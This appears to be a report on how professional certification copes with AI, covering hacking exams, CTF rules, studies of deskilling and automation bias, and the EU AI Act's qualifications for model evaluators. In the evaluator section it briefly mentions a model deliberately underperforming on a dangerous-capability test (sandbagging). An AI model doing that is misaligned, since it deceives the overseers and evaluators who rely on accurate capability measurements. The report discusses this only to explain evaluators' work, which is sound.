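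ISC2 bans all electronic devices from its exams. It tells candidates that since June 2026 its test centres have been able to check them with infrared and metal-detecting wands designed to find hidden cameras and other electronics. ISC2 treats AI as a subject to learn, and in April 2026 it published guidance on how its exams cover the security of AI systems (ISC2, 2026).

| Exam | What candidates may use | Main check |
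|---|---|---|
| OSCP+ (OffSec) | Notes and web search, but no chatbots | Webcam and screen-sharing on the candidate's computer |
| OSEE (OffSec) | Notes, web search and chatbots | Webcam and screen-sharing on the candidate's computer |
| TCM Security exams | AI, with disclosure | The candidate's own account in the report |
| GIAC exams | Printed books and notes | Usually a test centre |
| Practical exams at CREST | Notes and scripts uploaded in advance | Test-centre machines without internet |
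| CISSP (ISC2) | No electronic devices | Test centre with body scans |

### Enforcing a ban on the candidate's own computer

OffSec introduced remote proctoring in 2018 because it was seeing more attempts to cheat. The candidate shares every screen, scans the room with the webcam and runs a script that helps the proctor check the computer. OffSec says it allows no other electronic device near the desk. The proctors are full-time employees who have passed background checks, and at least one is on duty throughout.

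These checks have the same weaknesses as the home exams in accountancy, plus a few caused by the exam's length. The exam lasts almost 24 hours, so OffSec lets candidates sleep, take breaks and even move to another location. OffSec's *Academic Policy* forbids phones only at the workstation, so a candidate who has left the room can describe a problem to a chatbot from memory without the proctor seeing. The ban on chatbots also covers the report, but proctoring appears to end with the hacking, so candidates probably write much of the report unobserved.

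Candidates for hacking exams are learning to get round security controls, so some will be better than most accountancy students at hiding a program on their own computer.

OffSec records the sessions, and graders can compare the recording with the report for evidence of cheating. Someone who types a long, correct sequence of commands without first exploring the machine may be following instructions. However, a candidate who comes back from a break with the right idea may have thought of it during the break. OffSec revokes all of a cheater's certifications and bans them for life, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accusing anyone.

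GIAC has a more useful power for doubtful cases. If it sees anything odd about a result, it can order the candidate to retake the exam, which it says is not an accusation of wrongdoing. Its candidate agreement also lets it require an in-person exam without giving a reason. Honest candidates lose some time and can't appeal the order, but nobody has to decide whether they cheated. EC-Council's *Exam Security, Candidate Conduct & Compliance Review Policy* provides for random audits of exam sessions. OffSec could combine these ideas by inviting a random sample of successful candidates to a retest lasting a few hours in a supervised room, with new machines and no internet.

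Of these arrangements, CREST's gives the most convincing evidence of unaided skill, because the candidate never controls the exam computer. But candidates type short answers, which CREST marks automatically, and this is a less realistic task than writing a report for a client. One candidate also told CREST that someone sitting a practical exam in a test centre couldn't see the whole screen without scrolling. A 24-hour exam would be very hard to run in an ordinary test centre, so a certifier that moved its exam to one would probably have to test in less depth.

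### Disclosure at TCM Security

TCM Security, another company that sells training and practical exams, lets candidates use AI if they state in their report where, why and how they used it. They may not use it to generate answers or replace their own understanding, and they may not get help from other people. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* gives an example from an exam for security analysts, who look for signs of an attack. The candidate uploads a computer's event logs to Claude, asks it to highlight suspicious logins, then checks the results against a timeline built by hand.

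The company argues that AI is now a normal part of security work and that a total ban would make the exam unlike the job. But it thinks unrestricted use would defeat the purpose of certification, which is to confirm the holder can do the work. It compares AI to a calculator or a reference guide, whereas OffSec compares it to another person.

AI can be like a calculator or like a human accomplice, depending on how the candidate uses it. In the log example, the candidate chose what to look for and checked the answer, so the AI worked much like a calculator. An agent that is given a network address and gains full control of the target also chooses the method, as a human accomplice would. TCM Security's rule forbids that second use, at least in spirit.

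When an exam allows some uses of AI and requires candidates to disclose them, the candidates who break the rules write their own disclosures. Someone who let AI produce the answers would fail if they admitted it, so they have a reason to report less. The grader then reads a believable account of modest AI use, which the AI may also have written.

*Using LLMs on the Final*, from Carleton College in the United States, requires more detailed disclosure. Students must list which AI system they consulted for each part of a final exam and the exact prompts they used. They may use AI to produce text or images, but not to take actions for them. A grader can see from the prompts whether a student asked for an explanation or the whole answer, but students can still leave out the most revealing prompts. To prevent that, a certifier would have to supply the AI system and keep the record itself, which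 ABIM could also do.

Disclosure still has some value without verification. Graders can use it to decide which parts of an honest report to question, and it makes candidates think about what they share. Penetration testers handle clients' passwords and network plans, and a client may want to know whether a tester has sent them to an AI company.

### Free use in the OSEE

OffSec's *Get your OSEE certification with EXP-401* describes the OSEE as the company's most challenging certification. Candidates have 71 hours and 45 minutes for two assignments, each worth 50 points, or 25 for partial completion. The pass mark is 75, so they must finish one assignment and at least part of the other. They must write attack code that works reliably, and graders rerun it to check, according to OffSec's *OSEE Exam Guide*.

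OffSec doesn't explain why it allows chatbots here. It may have thought the tasks were too hard for AI to help much, which was reasonable when chatbots could write only simple attack code. If so, the exception works only while AI performs well below a good candidate, and the 2026 results make it doubtful that AI still does.

OffSec could give the exam to the best available agents whenever a major model appears. If the best agent scored 25 points alone, a person who passed with its help would probably have contributed a lot. A pass would prove very little about the person if the agent scored 75, and OffSec would then need to make the exam harder or ban AI. AISI had to build harder networks within months of an AI first completing its earlier one, so an exam that allows unrestricted use of AI might need new tasks every year.

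### Hacking competitions

Some people show their skill through competitions instead of certificates. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, teams solve security puzzles that each hide a "flag", a short piece of text worth points. A high ranking can get a student noticed by employers even without a degree or a paid certification.

AI has made CTF results much weaker evidence of ability. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF challenges in April 2026. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 teams enter a contest and ten of them can solve that many by themselves. If 30 of the weaker teams use an agent that does equally well, only 10 of the 40 teams at the top got there through their own ability. A strong team with an agent would probably do better still, so rankings would partly reflect who had built the best system around an AI model or could afford to run it longest. CTF results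 were already imperfect evidence about individuals, because most of the work happens in teams.

LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, has banned generative AI, including code completion, except for machine translation. Its *The no-LLM policy* argues that the most competitive strategy is now to improve one's AI agents instead of learning a type of puzzle. The organisers worry that beginners will give up when others solve a challenge with a single prompt, and that people will stop writing challenges if machines will solve them. They report that every team in their final wanted something done about the problem.

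The organisers considered milder rules, such as allowing only free models or banning only agents, but rejected them because a total ban is easier to understand and free models may soon be good enough to solve the challenges too. They say they won't enforce the ban, since players use their own computers and could run a model offline. Instead they rely on trust, as they already do for the rule against sharing flags.

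The argument for allowing AI comes from the CTF tradition of letting players use any tool that gets the flag. Attackers will use AI, so a contest without it trains people for a situation they may never face. The LakeCTF organisers sympathise with the tradition but think it is no longer sustainable. They accept that other teams may prefer to allow AI in their contests, and that the community could split.

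Separate contests with and without AI would make the rankings easier to interpret. The first would show who was best at building and directing agents, a skill valuable to employers, and the second would measure unaided skill as long as people kept to the rule. Trust may be enough when the prize is mainly fun and reputation among friends. If employers began to hire from the rankings, the temptation to cheat would grow, and the organisers would need a supervised final on computers they control.

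### What employers can check for themselves

When OffSec introduced proctoring, it described the OSCP as an indicator of skill and said that hiring managers and clients should be able to test those skills in their own screening. An employer might give an applicant two hours with a small test network on a company laptop, without AI, and then ask why the applicant tried one approach before another. For the next two hours, the applicant could use the firm's own agent and decide which of its findings to send to a client. The employer could then assess the applicant's performance with and without AI separately.

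Such trials are expensive, so employers use certificates to decide who gets one. Suppose each trial takes four hours of a senior tester's time. If 80% of certified applicants are good enough, the firm spends an average of five hours per suitable applicant. If cheating with AI lowers the share to 40%, it spends ten. A large security firm can spare the extra time, but a small business that buys one penetration test a year has nobody who could judge a trial, so it has to rely on the certificate or on the reputation of the company it hires.

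## Experiments on skill with and without AI

A certificate could show a client how well its holder works without AI, with AI, or both. The usual argument for testing people without AI, even if they will have it every day at work, is that somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes and needs the underlying skill to do it. This argument is made in both law and security. Experiments can test that claim, and can also show whether people who work with AI keep their skill and whether newcomers acquire it.

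### Do experienced people lose skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, published in a Lancet journal) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination decided whether the tool was switched on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

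The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had no record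 of how long each doctor spent looking. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The results of the examinations with AI are also hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had changed, using AI should have made up for much of the loss. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too, although a doctor who inspects the bowel less carefully also shows less of it to the AI.

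A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, but their first and last rates were about the same after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial is too small to rule out a modest effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

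Mori worked on both studies, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may concentrate less when working without it, then recover once they no longer have it at all. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that motivation and focus fell.

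If the problem is inattention, an exam is a poor way to detect it, because candidates concentrate during a test. A certifier would learn more from records of ordinary work, such as an endoscopist's detection rate on days when the AI is off.

### Learning a skill with AI

Newcomers to a task have no old skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant while learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program run several tasks at once. The participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes for two exercises, and the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

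The AI group averaged 4.15 points less on the 27-point quiz, which means the typical AI user did worse than about three-quarters of the people who worked without AI. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill programmers most need to find errors in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise and nobody with AI did.

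Screen recordings showed that participants used the assistant in six different ways.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
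| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The first and fourth rows should still worry anyone who grades portfolios, because both groups submitted AI-written code, and an examiner who saw only the code could not have told which programmers understood it.

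The trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it cannot show what they would remember after months of work. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, but this result hardly serves its commercial interests.

The pilot studies also produced evidence of cheating on unsupervised tests. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, some during the quiz, even though no certificate depended on the result. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could confirm from screen recordings that people followed the rule.

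Longer trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to AI raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

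The most relevant trial for professional credentials involved working patent lawyers. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a plan to give some of them a specialised tool for drafting and criticising patent claims. According to the newsletter The Signal, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part for three months. In a final task without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Most of the advantage came from senior lawyers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the control group.

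The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that in another 2026 trial, law students who used AI early, to piece together unfamiliar legal materials, were later better at applying the rules without it. The researchers had expected the opposite. The comparison group also used AI, but only to edit its final work, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI.

AI can therefore help or harm learning, and the way people use it probably accounts for much of the difference. A certifier cannot assume that someone trained with AI lacks the skill, or that someone who does good work with AI has it. The junior patent lawyers had the same tool for the same three months, and how much their skills differed became clear only when they did a task without AI.

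### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Whether unaided skill matters for supervision depends on what people do when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is mistaken. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically important mistakes into some of the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions.

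The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the mistakes were in three of the six cases, and that the doctors who received them averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the mistakes lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by an average of about 23 percentage points per case.

These doctors were free to ignore the AI and knew that it could be wrong. But they had all taken the course, so the trial can't show whether doctors without the course would have done even worse. Both groups also had AI, so the gap between them measures the harm from bad advice, not whether AI helps or harms on balance. A system that is wrong in half of all cases is much worse than any a hospital would knowingly use.

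People who agree with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured this by generating AI suggestions for every consultation but showing them to only some of the doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who didn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the apparent deference came from cases where doctors and the AI independently made the same mistake, and better unaided diagnosis would have prevented some of those errors.

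### Does expertise help people catch mistakes?

The most informative experiment on this point recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI system's answer, with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow us to divide the 736 decisions by who was right at first.

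| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the AI was wrong, doctors who had known the right answer without the AI kept it in 31 of 48 cases (65%), and doctors who had not known it never found it. The experiment strongly supports the idea that catching errors depends on unaided knowledge, at least for questions with a fixed answer. The result is less surprising than it looks, because doctors who made the same mistake as the AI had no disagreement to make them reconsider. On open-ended work, such as a long report, a reader may spot a contradiction without knowing the right conclusion.

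Doctors who knew the right answer still gave it up in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. When they judged that none of the linked sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, and the more persuasive errors may have been harder in other ways. But checking whether a source supports a claim is a separate skill from knowing dermatology, and an examiner could test it.

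These figures compare cases, but a certifier needs to know which people catch errors better. Studies comparing senior and junior staff come closer to showing this. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made diagnoses from images of the ear, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. When the two disagreed, professors rejected the AI's advice in 34% of cases, senior residents in 16% and junior residents in 20%. The professors and senior residents were better at judging when to reject it. After doing so, professors were right 42% of the time and senior residents 47%, while the study's totals imply only 17% for junior residents (8 of 48 cases).

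But even the professors were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI, and they did no better than senior residents. Professors rejected only 26 recommendations, so the sample is small, and job title is only a rough measure of skill.

Other evidence on expertise is inconsistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. Those results concern the benefit of mostly good advice. Ten studies of how expertise affected clinicians' use of the advice also had mixed results. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that people struggle to evaluate AI answers on unfamiliar legal issues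 and that junior lawyers struggle most. This fits the dermatology results, but it is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

Warnings seem to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of people told that an AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who had not been told. The warning also reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. But noticing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is much easier than recognising each one. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training.

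### When the AI does better alone

The case for human checkers assumes that a person and an AI do better together than the AI alone, but in medical trials they often haven't. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning when they had access to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did very well on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but again the pair did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

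In the dermatology experiment, doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone. Adding up the rows in which the AI was right gives 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for doctors with its help. The doctors were right in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 where it was right. In 61 of those 67, they kept their own wrong answer, and in the other six they abandoned a right answer that the AI shared. Rejecting good advice therefore did more harm than accepting bad advice, which happened in 17 cases.

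A doctor who always chose the better of their own answer and the AI's would have scored 94%. So the doctors knew things that the AI did not, but they missed most of the possible benefit of combining the two because they could not tell which answer to believe.

If every mistake mattered equally, always following the AI would have been the better policy. Human checking can still be worthwhile if the errors doctors catch are more harmful than the ones they introduce, but in this experiment they would have to be about 2.2 times as harmful just to break even. That ratio will rise as AI systems make fewer mistakes, unless people also become less likely to overrule them wrongly. The model in the experiment, Llama-4 Scout, was much less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

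### What the certificate should cover

The evidence favours testing people without AI, even for jobs in which they will always have it. There is fairly strong evidence that people seldom correct an AI's answer to a factual question unless they could have answered it themselves. The evidence is weaker on whether people with higher exam scores will catch more errors over a year of work, because the comparisons between people rely on job titles and small samples. The medical studies that link exam scores to patients' outcomes don't settle this, because they measured care rather than how well people caught AI mistakes.

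An unaided exam also gives learners a reason to practise. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces a ban on AI. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relied on signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer rounds of quick debugging. Ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6% less than average. There was no clear relation among users who had reached the finals of contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which filter out people who let AI do their practice for them. The rounds may also persuade people to practise properly, and the data cannot separate the two effects. Either effect would be useful to a licensing body, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because skilled programmers also solve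 more problems at the first attempt.

An exam taken without AI would still not show whether candidates can catch an AI's mistakes. The dermatologists abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI wrongly disagreed. On a test without AI, they would have been marked correct in all 48. Certifiers should therefore also test this skill, as in the exercise proposed for the bar exam, where candidates look for mistakes in an AI-written legal analysis.

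A test of whether candidates can catch AI errors has to include plenty of correct AI answers, because otherwise a candidate could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If the AI is right on 30 questions and wrong on 10, a candidate who accepts every answer without reading it scores 75%, and one who rejects every answer catches all ten errors. The certifier would need to report how often a candidate accepts good advice and how often they resist bad advice, and set a minimum for each.

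Ten errors are also too few to judge a candidate. For someone who would catch 65% of errors in the long run, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten errors and about 7.5 with forty. If AI made mistakes 5% of the time at work, an exam with forty errors at the same rate would need 800 questions. In practice, the exam would need a much higher error rate than the job, which would make candidates more suspicious than usual. Their scores would probably overstate how alert they are in ordinary work. Exams are unsuited to detecting the lapse of attention suspected in Poland for the same reason.

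Certifiers could measure both abilities in one sitting by copying the dermatology experiment. The candidate commits to an answer, sees one from the certifier's own AI system, and may then revise. The first answers give an ordinary unaided score, and the revisions show how the candidate handles advice. This works only in a supervised room. Committing to an answer first may also make people stick to it more than they would at work, where many will read the AI's suggestion before forming a view.

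A certificate for assisted performance alone would be harder to interpret. The result would depend on the AI system as much as on the person, so the certificate would have to name the system and would go out of date when a better one replaced it. Someone who contributed nothing could also earn the certificate, so the certifier would need to give the AI the same exam by itself, as OffSec could with the OSEE. If certified people with AI score no higher than the AI does, the certifier should ask which other parts of the job still need a qualified person.

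## The European Union's rules on who may evaluate AI models

No licensing exam exists for the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, these evaluators show their competence mainly through degrees, publications and experience. AI can help someone acquire several of these qualifications, just as it can help a candidate pass an exam.

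The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so advanced that their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm to society. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

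These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

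The Act does not explain in detail how to evaluate a model, so the Commission had independent experts write the Code. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and adds that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said it would not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

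Under that chapter, a developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large numbers of people. The developer must both run its own tests on the model and have independent external evaluators test it. The developer can skip the external tests if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

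### The qualifications in the Code

Appendix 3.4 requires each evaluation team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of an online guide to the Act run by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The appendix gives three "indicative qualifications":

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
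- having developed a published method for evaluating models for the risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or related work

One of these is enough, and because they are only indicative, a person with none could still qualify. Each can count as evidence of either technical expertise or knowledge of the risk. A virologist with three years in a laboratory could provide a team's biological knowledge without having tested an AI model, as long as a colleague had the technical expertise.

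Appendix 3.5 is stricter about external evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The appendix doesn't define "significant expertise" or specify how an evaluator should demonstrate skill.

External evaluators are often organisations. An organisation may have earned its reputation through people who have since left, and it may assign the next evaluation to someone it has only just hired.

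### What the qualifications show when AI can help

Suppose a model does badly on a test of whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to answer. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or a bug in the test software may have lowered the score. The evaluator has to work out which explanation is right.

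An AI system can search thousands of pages of test records and propose an explanation, but the evaluator needs enough skill to notice if the explanation is wrong. The dermatologists in the last section never corrected an AI's wrong answer unless they had known the right one beforehand. Evaluators also need unaided skill because the AI system that helps them may be closely related to the model they are testing and share its faults. Using another company's system reduces this risk, but someone still has to decide what to do when the two systems disagree.

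A PhD takes years and usually ends with an oral exam, so it is harder to get with a chatbot's help than a pass in a take-home exam. A PhD from 2015 was earned without a chatbot's help, but it is old evidence of what the holder can do. For a PhD from 2026, AI may have done much of the analysis and writing, in which case the oral exam is the best evidence that the holder understood the work.

Publications are weaker evidence because peer reviewers judge the paper and seldom question its authors in person. AI can now help with every stage of a paper, including any experiments run on a computer. Even before AI, it was hard to tell from a long list of authors what each person had done.

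Experience developing an evaluation method is more relevant to evaluating AI models than a general research degree. Wide use gives some protection against poor work, since other teams have a chance to find bugs in the method. But AI can write both the test questions and the software that runs them, and people may adopt a method mainly because it is free and convenient. Someone who designed a good test may also be poor at interpreting a surprising result.

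AI can't shorten three years of work experience, but it can do much of the work during those years. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant. An employer can more easily confirm that someone held a job than what they learned in it. Experience also becomes outdated quickly in this field. An evaluator who started in late 2023 began with chatbots that mostly answered questions, but today's agents can break into a simulated company network by themselves.

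Security protocols and confidentiality agreements are worth requiring because a careless evaluator could leak a dangerous model or the details of how to misuse it. However, they don't show whether an evaluator has good judgement, with or without AI.

None of these qualifications is direct evidence of the decisions an evaluator makes during a test. Martino Lena points out that safety testing involves choices about what counts as conclusive and when to stop, and that developers do not have to disclose them as choices. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices. If evaluators also had to record and justify their choices, a reader could learn something about their judgement, although AI could help write the justifications.

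### One qualification or two?

The rule is generous because it accepts any one of several qualifications. Suppose half of all applicants are good evaluators, and that for each of three qualifications (publications, an evaluation method and work experience), 60% of the good applicants and 15% of the poor ones have it. Now suppose AI raises the share of poor applicants with publications from 15% to 40%, and does the same for evaluation methods, but doesn't affect work experience.

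| Rule | Good applicants who qualify | Poor applicants who qualify, before and after AI | Share of qualified applicants who are good, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one qualification | 94% | 39%, then 69% | 71%, then 57% |
| At least two qualifications | 65% | 6%, then 23% | 91%, then 74% |

With AI, a person who meets the generous rule is only slightly more likely to be a good evaluator than an applicant picked at random. Requiring two qualifications would keep out many more poor evaluators, but it would also exclude about a third of the good ones. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the qualifications are independent. In reality the same people tend to have several, so the difference between the rules would be smaller.

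### Why the Code has no exam

Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows how to write a good exam for evaluators. Evaluators' methods change too fast for a job analysis every seven to ten years, and the field may have too few experienced people for a large survey. The panel setting the pass mark would have to come from the same small group as the candidates.

An exam introduced too early could also do harm. It would probably test the methods that were popular when it was written, which would encourage evaluators to practise those instead of looking for new dangers. Requiring a particular degree would exclude talented people who learned to attack AI models outside universities. Under the Code's broad list, they can qualify through "equivalent" experience. Most employers hire on this kind of evidence, and they can watch a new recruit at work before trusting them with anything important.

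This is a good reason to use track records for now, but a less convincing reason to rely on them alone, because a short practical test can show that someone cannot do an essential part of the job even if it doesn't cover the rest. The qualifications in the Code are indicative, so a developer could add such a test without changing the rules.

### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

The Code also lets a developer assess a model without an external evaluator if it searched early but failed to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions.

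During the drafting of the Code, the think tank interface recommended an exemption of this kind, with a four-week search, because external evaluation was a young field. It thought that requiring outside assessment by default would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to set up a clear accreditation scheme for assessors, which the Code does not include.

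The exemption is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, since a shortage could otherwise block a model that poses little risk. But the developer judges the applicants and may save time and money if none qualifies. It also sets the terms of the call, and a call that offers low pay or poor access to the model could stay open for 20 business days without attracting a good application. The AI Office would need to check the terms of the call and the reasons for rejecting each applicant, as well as the dates.

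The Code doesn't specify how large an allowance to make for the missing evaluation. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it completes fewer than 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and its own team measures 40%. If outside teams have usually found scores 5 to 15 points higher because they were better at eliciting a model's abilities, the true figure could be as high as 55%. A cautious developer would add safeguards or delay the release, but a less cautious one could release the model and mention the uncertainty in its report.

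Shortages should become less common if developers plan ahead. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so a search and an evaluation together take about eight weeks.

### Who does the testing and who chooses them

A small group of specialist organisations and government institutes does much of the external testing of leading models. METR and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also hire companies that specialise in biology or computer security.

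The developer chooses its own evaluators for tests before release. Its report to the AI Office must explain the choice in terms of the qualification criteria and include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can check this explanation, but outsiders may never see it because, according to CSET, the Code requires developers to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions.

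A developer has reasons to want a competent evaluator, because a missed danger could do it serious harm later, but also to prefer one who asks for little access and seldom causes delays. Either kind of evaluator could meet the Code's criteria. Evaluators often get restricted access and little time, so when they find no danger, the reason may be these conditions as much as poor skill.

The rules are more open about who may evaluate a model once it is on sale. Developers must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish their criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. They normally can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Publication helps outsiders judge the evaluators' competence, because other researchers can try to reproduce the findings.

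### Competence requirements elsewhere in the Act

The Act also regulates high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses one to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires the system's developer to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system.

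Neither article requires an exam. The employer decides what competence is necessary, and a training course is the easiest evidence to document. But the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training does not reliably prevent automation bias. An employer could get better evidence by testing whether its overseers can spot wrong outputs among right ones.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people see the same confident suggestion from the system and tend to trust it.

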